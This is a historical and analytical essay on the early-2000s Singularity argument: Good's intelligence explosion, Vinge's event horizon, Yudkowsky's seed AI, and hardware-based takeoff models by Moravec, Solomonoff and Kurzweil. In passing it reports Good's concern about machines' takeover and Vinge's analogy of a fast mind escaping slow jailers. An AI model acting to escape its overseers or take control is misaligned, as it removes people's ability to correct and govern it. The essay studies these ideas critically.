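# Recursive self-improvement and rapid takeoff: the Singularity argument of the early 2000s

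## Where the argument came from and who took it up

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) improves the design of AI, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. Around 2000, a small group of writers and programmers, most of whom knew each other from internet mailing lists, believed that a machine able to do this would pass human intelligence and then far exceed it within years, days or even hours. They called the event the Singularity. Many of them concluded that building such a machine was the most urgent work in the world, though some later decided that making it safe had to come first.

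These writers use "superintelligence" to mean a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It is "hard" if it takes hours to months and "soft" if it takes years or decades. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI with the breadth of human ability, though before about 2005 most of these writers said "real AI" or "transhuman AI".

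### Good's paragraph

The central idea is a generation older than the group. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and had worked there with some of the first electronic computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spent much of the paper on a theory of how the brain works, which he adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, and guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He had been giving talks on the subject since October 1962 and finished a first draft in April 1963, according to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. What later readers remembered was one paragraph. Its argument runs roughly like this:

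1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
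5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people ever need to make.

The first step is a definition, the second is plainly true, and the third follows from them. The argument depends on the fourth, where Good wrote "unquestionably" and added three references but no further argument. The definition doesn't rule out that each successor could be harder to improve than the one before, even for a machine that out-designs every human engineer. In that case the sequence would slow down and level off.

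The argument is also conditional, because it starts from a machine that is already more intelligent than any person. Good had a separate reason for thinking that people would build one. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good granted that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought that if engineers could build one at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He called this "fairly probable", which is much weaker than "unquestionably". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

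Barrat pointed out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people usually leave out two parts of the paper when they quote it. One is the opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The other is a condition on the "last invention" line, which holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd because Good hoped the machine would explain to its designers how to control it, and did not suppose they would already know. The machine would therefore have to be quite docile before anyone had learned how to make it so.

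Good's 1965 paper gave reasons both to hurry and to worry, and he kept returning to the worry. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes a 1959 passage in which Good already described the explosion, said that it could lead to utopia or to extermination, and thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he proposed founding an association to consider the implications, and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" in the 1965 paper's opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing the machines' takeover. He wrote this in a biographical note for an award, and Barrat later obtained the note from Good's former assistant.

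Good, too, had predecessors. Lukeprog also quotes lectures of 1949 in which the mathematician John von Neumann described a threshold of complexity. Machines below it build simpler machines, but above it the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Good added that a machine's own skill at designing machines makes the improvement feed back on itself.

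### What Vinge added

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the event its name. He had been speaking about it since the 1980s and set the idea out in full at a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, defined the coming change by its cause, the creation by technology "of entities with greater-than-human intelligence", and listed four ways in which it might happen:

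- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

The first three depend on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had teased him that AI enthusiasts had been predicting it "within thirty years" for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

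Vinge quoted Good's paragraph, including the clause about docility, and thought Good had caught the essence of the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also gave his own reason for expecting the change to be fast. Animals adapt, but mostly no faster than natural selection can work, because each trial takes place in the world and animals die in the process. Humans can run the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such trials much faster still would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals, and that they would produce even more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale. He thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, and that the world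 could have left the human era a month or two later, or even a day or two later.

Vinge acknowledged that this is an analogy. It shows that he thought the main limit on progress was the time that thinking takes. Anyone who believes that progress is limited mainly by experiments, factories or other people will expect faster thought to have a smaller effect.

Vinge's best-known addition concerns prediction. He reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their strangest inventions millions of years ahead, but honest extrapolation now brought them to the unknowable within decades. Five years later, in a message of September 1998, he was more cautious. In *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), he claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress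 which followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He kept the word "singularity", however. In a second message that week, he explained that "horizon", which others on the list had suggested, sounded too much like earlier technological changes, to which the human mind had been flexible enough to adjust. He expected a difference more like the one between a chimpanzee and a human.

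This rested on a distinction between a faster mind and a better one. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way to escape. Vinge called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity", meaning a human-like mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at enormous speed. It is doubtful that a thousand years of dog experience would produce a single human insight. If that is right, speed alone does not make a mind better, and a forecast of faster hardware is not enough to predict better minds. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, although the strong kind was what mattered. He also admitted that it was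 hard to say precisely what the strong kind would be like, and the same difficulty recurs whenever someone asks how an AI gets from thinking faster to thinking better.

Vinge thought superhumanity could also come through intelligence amplification, his term for using computers and networks to improve people. He thought this was very likely much easier than building AI from scratch, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He also argued in 1993 that competition between nations and firms made the Singularity unstoppable. In 1998 he listed three broad possibilities: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, or no Singularity. Pressed to bet, his first choice was a very hard takeoff arising from large numbers of small distributed systems, and his second was no Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third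 with a gentle takeoff in which people and machines merge into a kind of social organism.

### Three claims that share a word

By the late 1990s people were using "Singularity" for several different things, and some disputes about it arose because people meant different things by the word. Its earliest appearance in this context was already ambiguous. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge quoted the remark and observed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the Singularity.

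In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, sorted the meanings of "Singularity" into three schools. He gave each school a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

Accelerating change is the view that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. In its strong form, the view is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to estimate when AI will arrive. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) placed the Singularity before 2050, according to Reason (2007).

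Vinge's "event horizon" is a claim about prediction. Human brains have produced every technology so far, and he argues that once something smarter does the inventing, the future becomes strange in a fundamentally different way. In the strong form of the claim, nobody can predict anything about that future, just as nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as Deep Blue. The example does not fully support this, because a weak player can predict who will probably win. Similar predictions about outcomes might still be possible after a superintelligence arrives.

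The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence helps produce further technology, which can raise intelligence again. In the strong form of the argument, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky borrowed this idea from nuclear fission, where a chain reaction grows if each split atom causes more than one other to split on average, and dies away if it causes fewer. In this account, intelligence then increases at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, and reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

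Yudkowsky's main observation was that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. That prediction contradicts the strong event horizon claim, under which such forecasts are impossible. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because smarter minds building the chips would not improve them at the pace human engineers had set.

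The scheme is useful, but it came from an advocate of the third school, and it separates people more neatly than their views allow. Within a few pages, Vinge's 1993 essay opens with acceleration, draws its dates from a hardware trend, describes the opaque wall and quotes Good on the intelligence explosion. It is safer to treat the three schools as claims that one person can hold together, in stronger or weaker versions, and to check which of them a given argument depends on.

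The argument of the early 2000s is the third. It draws on accelerating change mainly for dates, and on the event horizon for a warning about what can be known afterwards. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who wrote about superintelligence from the late 1990s onwards, described the version that became standard. In his account, a "seed AI", a machine intelligence advanced enough and easy enough to modify, designs a smarter version of itself. That version does the same, each cycle is faster than the last, and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. The term "seed AI" was Yudkowsky's, for a program that starts below human ability but can understand and redesign itself. Good's loop begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone, whereas a seed AI has to improve itself to reach that point. The philosopher Chalmers later noted in *The Singularity* that many people now use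 "Singularity" simply as a name for the intelligence explosion.

### The mailing lists and the institute

The people who took up these ideas found one another through transhumanism, the view that humans can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Max More, a British-born philosopher who had moved to California, founded the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. The Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991, mattered more than the magazine or the conferences. Its subscribers argued about nanotechnology, cryonics, uploading (copying a human mind into a computer), free markets and the Singularity. Bostrom thought the best of these discussions were well ahead of anything in printed books or journals, though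 he conceded that the quality varied. Subscribers disagreed about the Singularity, and the Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* said that not all transhumanists accepted it as a useful notion.

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, partly to give such ideas a more academic forum.

That same year Robin Hanson, an economist and a regular on the Extropians list, decided that discussion of Vinge's idea had been too diffuse to test it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people to write comments, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whose estimates of the brain's computing power were used for most of the group's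 predicted dates. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join an open debate on the Extropians list. Several of the commentators, including Hanson, doubted both the predicted speed and the opaque wall.

Yudkowsky, who was born in September 1979, wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen. He wanted less debate, and on 5 April 1999 he told the Extropians that he was starting his own list for "Singularitarians". According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the word, a list member called Mark Plus had coined it, and Yudkowsky asked for it and redefined it to mean an activist who works to bring the Singularity about. (Kurzweil later used the word for anyone who has understood the idea and reflected on what it means for their own life.) Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, described people who wanted the Singularity "as fast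 as possible" and would pool time, brains, influence and money to get it. He noted that brains were in oversupply relative to money, so he would relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. The charter excluded futurist debate, philosophy, ethics and morality, though a member could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal. Yudkowsky's thinking changed considerably over the next two years, and by then he was publishing at length on how to give an AI good goals.

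The announcement set the list's launch for Sunday, 11 April 1999. The charter gives the date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats it, but 11 March was a Thursday and fell before the announcement.

Another list, SL4, had its first message on 6 February 2000. Its name is short for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future technology is to a given audience. The list was for people who could discuss technologies at that level calmly. One early subscriber, in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, remembered it as an offshoot of the Extropians list where AGI was the main subject. Much of the technical argument about seed AI took place there.

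On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins. According to the Timelines chronology, its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals stay good for people while it improves itself. Building such an AI remained the institute's official mission for its first six years. In 2007 it added support for outside research to the mission, along with the words "safe" and "stable". Ben Goertzel became its director of research the same year. He was an AI researcher and entrepreneur who had been trying to build general AI since the 1990s and had helped to popularise the term AGI. He held the post until 2010, working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. In 2013 the institute renamed itself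 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes most of the documents that set out the plan to build a seed AI. They are evidence of what the group believed at the time, but a poor guide to what Yudkowsky, its most prolific member, believes now.

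## The argument from faster computers

The simplest version of the argument starts from Moore's law and the fact that people do the work that makes computers faster. If computers did that work themselves, each gain in speed would make the next gain come sooner. This version does not depend on any theory of intelligence.

### The speed explosion

Yudkowsky used this argument against Hanson on the Extropians list in November 1996. Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky (1996), in a message to the list, answered that no extra smartness was necessary, because "recursive Moore's Law" would outrun any such difficulty. Two days later he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity". Its opening, in the form that Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied onto a blog, runs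 on the same reasoning:

1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. Those two years consist of researchers' work, so speed really doubles every two years of the researchers' own time.
3. Suppose that programs as capable as human researchers take over, running on the computers they design. After two years, their speed doubles.
4. They now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on.

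The doubling times, in years, form the series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., which sums to 4, so speed would pass every finite value within four years. Most of the growth comes near the end. After three years the machines are only four times as fast as when they started, and they become a thousand times as fast about a day and a half before the limit. If the researchers moved to better chips continuously instead of waiting for each full doubling, the limit would come after about 2.9 years.

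Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI began as a field, had reached a similar result eleven years earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, counted researchers instead of timing them. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. He then wrote two equations:

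- dc/dt = Rx. Money adds artificial researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac. The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community.

He chose A so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years. For any positive R, c then reaches infinity at a finite time. If R is 1, which means spending enough each year to match the whole human community at starting prices, this takes under five years. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that spending and about 21 with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time to reach infinity less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing.

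Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. He calculated that they would cost $100 million by 2025, and that spending $10 million a year from then on would bring the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He didn't believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also pointed to the model's weakest part, the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he called the expectation of more "a faith based on performance of the past". He thought the main bottleneck was the lack of a general theory of problem solving,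 which might be anywhere from one to fifty years away.

Both derivations assume that progress is proportional to the thought that goes into it. Hanson replied in 1996 that computer power is not smartness, and that the doubling per subjective year needed a more detailed argument. In September 1998 he wrote on the list that if progress depends on the thinking of all humanity, it is hard to see why computers failed to improve for so long while the population grew. If it depends on the thinking of hardware researchers, then doubling their number should double the pace, and he didn't expect that it would. Hal Finney, another subscriber, made a related objection in 1999 to similar equations by Moravec. He argued that returns would diminish, and that a growing crowd of computers and people would lose effort to "friction".

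The objection about crowds is a bigger problem for Solomonoff's model than for Yudkowsky's, since one engineer thinking twice as fast has nobody extra to coordinate with. But Yudkowsky's version still assumes that each doubling takes no more thought than the last. If each one takes 50% more thought than the last, the series still reaches a limit, but in eight years instead of four. If each one takes twice as much thought, every doubling takes two years and the pace never increases.

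By 1998 Yudkowsky no longer defended the argument as a forecast. The day before Hanson's message, he had called it "specious" unless the person making it could explain exactly how engineers would reach a given level of computing. In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky said the passage illustrated positive feedback and "does not describe a plausible situation", since nothing justified an endless run of doublings. He still considered it a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson answered that the passage was "by far the most technical argument" on timing he had found on Yudkowsky's pages. He had reason to be dissatisfied, because a scenario can serve as a lower bound only if its assumptions hold, and Yudkowsky had just given one up.

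### How much computing a brain needs

The argument predicts how long the explosion would last but not when it would start. Most of its proponents based the start date on Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, whose function researchers understood and robot vision programs could partly reproduce. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling up gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

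Moravec checked his estimate for the whole brain against Deep Blue, which had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. That is about a thirtieth of the estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the check shows little more than that the numbers are compatible. The extrapolation from the retina is more speculative, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as a thin sheet of tissue specialised for vision.

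Moravec's estimate had already moved twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he recalled that in 1974 he had estimated 10^12 operations a second by comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits. The retina method gave him 10^13 in the 1980s, when he scaled up by the number of neurons, and 10^14 in the 1990s, when he scaled up by volume. In 1998 he expected machines of that power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. In 1988 he had expected a sufficiently powerful supercomputer before 2010. Finney (1999), in a message to the Extropians, was amused that Moravec now expected human-level machines in 2040.

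But a tenfold error would shift the predicted date by only a little over three years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec thought it did in the late 1990s. A later report from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second would be enough to match what the brain does, a range that includes Moravec's figure. That range spans a factor of ten thousand, which is 13 years of yearly doublings or 27 years of doublings every two years. The dates in "Staring into the Singularity" varied similarly. The opening that Papworth copied gave 2021, while the passage that Hanson quoted in 1998 predicted that computers would reach human equivalence around 2035.

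A sufficiently powerful computer would still need the right program. Moravec's adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed. In *Power and Presence* (1998) he pointed out that from 1960 to 1990 AI programs had run on about 1 MIPS, roughly an insect's worth by his scale, because budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. Once the available power rose past 100 MIPS in the 1990s, machines began reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country. On this view, researchers find the programs once they have machines powerful enough to try them on. The history gives this view some support, but it covers only the range from an insect's computing power to something like a small fish's, and Moravec was extrapolating from it to a human's.

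### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil made hardware trends famous well beyond the mailing lists. He presented his "law of accelerating returns" in a 2001 essay and at greater length in *The Singularity Is Near*. He added to the idea of accelerating change the claim that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. He drew a single curve through a century of computing machines, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and predicted the Singularity for 2045.

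Those dates come from different mathematics than the speed explosion, though they can look like a slower version of it. Kurzweil (2005) set out the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the book. He supposed that the power of computers is proportional to knowledge of how to build them, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computer power. These assumptions give exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. He then let spending on computing grow exponentially as well, which gives a double exponential, in which the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

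The formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century data implies a doubling time of about 15 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and computing speed remains finite in every year. According to the formula, $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain, which he took to be 10^16 calculations a second, around 2023, and that of the whole human race around 2049. The trend doesn't change when machines reach human level, because the equations stay the same when computers replace human researchers. It continues through the 16 years between 2029 and 2045, whereas in Yudkowsky's series everything after human equivalence happens within four years.

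A small change in the assumed feedback can determine whether a model produces a singularity. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed, whereas Kurzweil assumed that it adds to speed. Moravec's assumption gives Moore's law if human researchers work at a steady pace. If computers do the research at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec later tried growth rates of the form dx/dt = x^a and was surprised that setting a to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) shows that growth is exponential when a is 1, and that any a above 1 gives a singularity, which comes later the closer a is to 1.

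Kurzweil knew this, having worked through the same family of equations in his appendix. He rejected the explosive ones because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy, and because the data fitted a double exponential. Finite resources rule out infinite growth, but they don't rule out explosive growth up to some very distant limit. The data come from a century in which humans did the research, so they may not predict what happens once machines do it. His smooth forecast also depends on the assumption that innovations add to computer power, which he admitted was conservative because in practice they multiply one another's effects.

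### Time that thought cannot shorten

Computers already help engineers design computers, but progress in chips has not been explosive. Damien Sullivan (1998) made this point on the Extropians list on the same day as Hanson's message. An engineer builds one chip, uses it to design a faster one, and uses that to design a third. Sullivan doubted that anyone could build current chips without their predecessors. Growth had so far been exponential, and Sullivan saw no reason why extending the loop should make it explosive.

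Yudkowsky accepted much of this ten years later. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) he asked what would happen if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had only computers from 1998, or had computers from 2018. He guessed that a doubling would take 19 months with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18, because computing power was not what limited the engineers. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would connect many old machines together and hardly notice the cost. Neither of them worked at Intel, so his figures are only a guess.

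Yudkowsky argued that engineers who run on computers are in a different position from engineers who only use them. He imagined the whole economy, researchers included, as software running on its own chips. Given chips six doublings ahead, it would develop 64 times as fast by the calendar. If its minds ran a thousand times faster than ours, a stall in chip design that lasted ten years of its own time would delay it by less than four calendar days. He conceded that this cannot be tested against the record of Moore's law. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so "doubling every 18 months" and "doubling every 18 months of researchers' time" fit the past equally well.

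He got this result by assuming that robots, sensors and factories speed up along with the researchers. If they don't, a two-year doubling might consist of a year and a half of thinking, which halves each time the machines double in speed, and half a year of fabrication, which stays the same.

| Doubling | Years taken, all thinking | Running total | Years taken, with fabrication | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
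| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.69 | 4.81 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 3.88 | 0.59 | 5.41 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 8.00 |

When fabrication time is included, the time per doubling falls and levels off near half a year. The total time grows without limit as the doublings continue, so speed never becomes infinite and growth settles into an ordinary exponential. Without fabrication time, the argument becomes absurd quite early, because by the twentieth doubling the researchers have about two minutes to design, make and install a new generation of machines.

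This removes the singularity in the mathematical sense, but growth is still very fast. Computer speed eventually quadruples every year, compared with growth of about 40 percent a year under human researchers. A thousandfold gain takes 8 years instead of 20, and a millionfold gain takes 13 instead of 40. Under Amdahl's law, if a quarter of a job cannot go faster, the whole job can go at most four times as fast. If fabrication took one of the two years, the pace could at most double.

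The disagreement is about how quickly factories can produce new hardware. There is some evidence that production time can shrink. Moravec noted that the time to bring a new generation of computers to market fell from two years to under nine months during the 1980s, as engineers automated more of the design. But building a new chip plant involves physical processes, such as concrete setting, that more thinking does not speed up. Yudkowsky's 1998 list of assumptions included at least one "fast-infrastructure technology" that could produce massive computing power in a short time, such as molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical building of objects atom by atom. Without such a technology, an AI could improve faster than the factories allowed only by improving its software.

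### What hardware has done since

Computers may also keep getting faster without making much difference. The Australian economist John Quiggin considered this possibility in *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's book. He thought the appeal to Moore's law was the only part "worth taking seriously". The book had taken six weeks to reach him by post from the United States, about as long as a delivery by steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time.

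Quiggin thought the outcome depended on demand. If people buy only slightly more computing as it gets cheaper, its share of the economy shrinks until it is almost free and adds little to growth. If they buy so much more that total spending rises, computing takes over one industry after another, and each begins to improve as fast as chips do. His example was communications, where the rate of technical progress had jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990. In 2005 demand seemed to him just responsive enough for total spending to rise. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but unlike most critics he would not rule out an unprecedented acceleration in growth.

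Moravec's forecast for hardware has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, can do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second at ordinary precision, close to the 100 trillion he forecast and at not much above his price. Kurzweil's forecast of 10^16 operations a second for $1,000 by 2023 was too early. But Moravec was wrong about how people would use the hardware. He expected AI to arrive only once machines were cheap, because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. Companies have instead built data centres for AI that are far larger than any supercomputer of 1998.

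Quiggin thought rising spending could transform the economy, but it is weak evidence about the loop, which depends on how fast the chips themselves improve. At its 2022 launch price, the RTX 4090 gave about 5 × 10^13 operations a second per $1,000. Under Kurzweil's formula, hardware would have reached that level around 2016. Computing had become cheaper, but by this rough measure it was some seven years behind his curve.

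That doesn't refute the 1996 argument, which predicts faster doublings only once machines do the research. Human engineers led the design of those chips. A proper test would track how long each gain in performance per dollar takes as AI does more of the design work, with spending held constant. Even if the gains came faster, an explosion would also need factories that could produce the new designs quickly enough.

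## The argument from a program that redesigns itself

An AI can improve its own software without waiting for a chip factory. Yudkowsky developed this version of the argument in the most detail. He began in response to More, who had accepted in a comment for Hanson's 1998 debate that people would build human-level AI but doubted that it would jump from there to superintelligence. Yudkowsky tried to list every property of a self-improving AI that was relevant to this objection, and realised that the list should be a separate page. On 7 September he announced the half-finished, 210-kilobyte result, *Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), where "transhuman" means smarter than human.

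Yudkowsky kept reworking the design for four years. A companion page, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), applies the design to More's objection and describes how the improvement would unfold. In May 2000 he announced a new version, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000), with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." By 2001 the design was called *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. The most careful statement of it is *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a chapter for a book that Goertzel co-edited.

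### What a seed AI is

In a November 1999 message, Yudkowsky described a seed AI as one that rewrites its own architecture as well as its source code, with each redesign making it better at the next. He expected this to continue until the AI either reached the limits of the available hardware or became intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", such as nanotechnology, which it could use to make as much hardware as it needed.

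Yudkowsky thought intelligence came from many specialised parts working together, so programmers would have to build a crude version of every part of a seed AI before self-improvement could contribute much. He rejected the idea that a small, stupid program could bootstrap itself into a mind, writing in 2002 that recursive self-improvement is a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He blamed the failures of earlier AI research on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle that would explain intelligence. In a message of February 2002, *AI:This is how we do it* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he guessed that 80 percent of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10 percent into making it self-improving and 10 percent into making it Friendly. The first milestone in *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was to get the parts working in isolation, and the second was to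 have them produce together one "choreographed" thought, with every step worked out by the designers in advance.

What distinguishes a seed AI is the order in which its abilities arrive. In the human line, evolution built up a great deal of complicated special-purpose machinery first and reached general intelligence last, so the older parts of the brain had no time to adapt to it. A seed AI would have a little general intelligence from early on, and could use it to help build everything else. Yudkowsky acknowledged a chicken-and-egg problem here. A weak AI can understand only small parts of itself, and only where its programmers supply a clear measure of success. He divided the work into four stages:

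1. The AI does no more than an optimising compiler, an ordinary tool that makes a program run faster without changing what it does.
2. The AI understands a handful of its components and improves them, but this hardly speeds up the project.
3. The AI does a significant share of the work, while almost all the overall progress still comes from the programmers' creativity.
4. The AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time.

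He said the list ends there because AI researchers treated anything further as taboo, but he went on to describe later stages, in which an AI contributes as much as its programmers and then more. At some point the AI reaches "open-ended self-improvement", when the improvements it can find at one level make it intelligent enough to find a new set at the next, with no programmers involved.

Most self-improving software never gets near that point. A compiler has a fixed set of routines and can make no further improvements once it has applied them all. A program that searches through possible changes can find more improvements with more computing power, but Yudkowsky thought steady gains would require exponentially more power. In both cases the program that makes the improvements stays the same.

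He called a process weakly self-improving if an unchanging improver works on material that builds on itself. Evolution does this with genes, and human brains do it with culture, since knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge while the brain stays much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also make the improver better. He concluded that the growth of human culture sets neither a minimum for a seed AI's early progress nor a maximum for its later progress. He gave the same reply to Hanson, who in 1998 had wanted to judge the AI by how human abilities had grown. But if human growth is no guide to the speed of a strongly self-improving process, it doesn't support a high estimate either.

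### Power, efficiency and intelligence

*Singularity Analysis* reduces the seed AI's progress to three quantities:

- Power is raw computing power. In the short term it is fixed, or has a maximum, even if that maximum is the whole internet.
- Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power.
- Intelligence is the ability to do useful things, including improving the program's own code.

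A gain in intelligence lets the AI optimise its code further. The more efficient code makes the AI more intelligent on the same computing power, and the loop repeats. Increases in computing power become part of this loop only later, once the AI can design better circuits or help develop nanotechnology.

The outcome depends on how much of each gain carries over into the next cycle of self-improvement. If extra intelligence brings almost no extra efficiency, the gains shrink to nothing and the AI has "bottlenecked". Yudkowsky thought the AI might get past some bottlenecks by running ten times slower, which would let it search as widely as it could with ten times the power. This might not work if the bottleneck came from a poor architecture.

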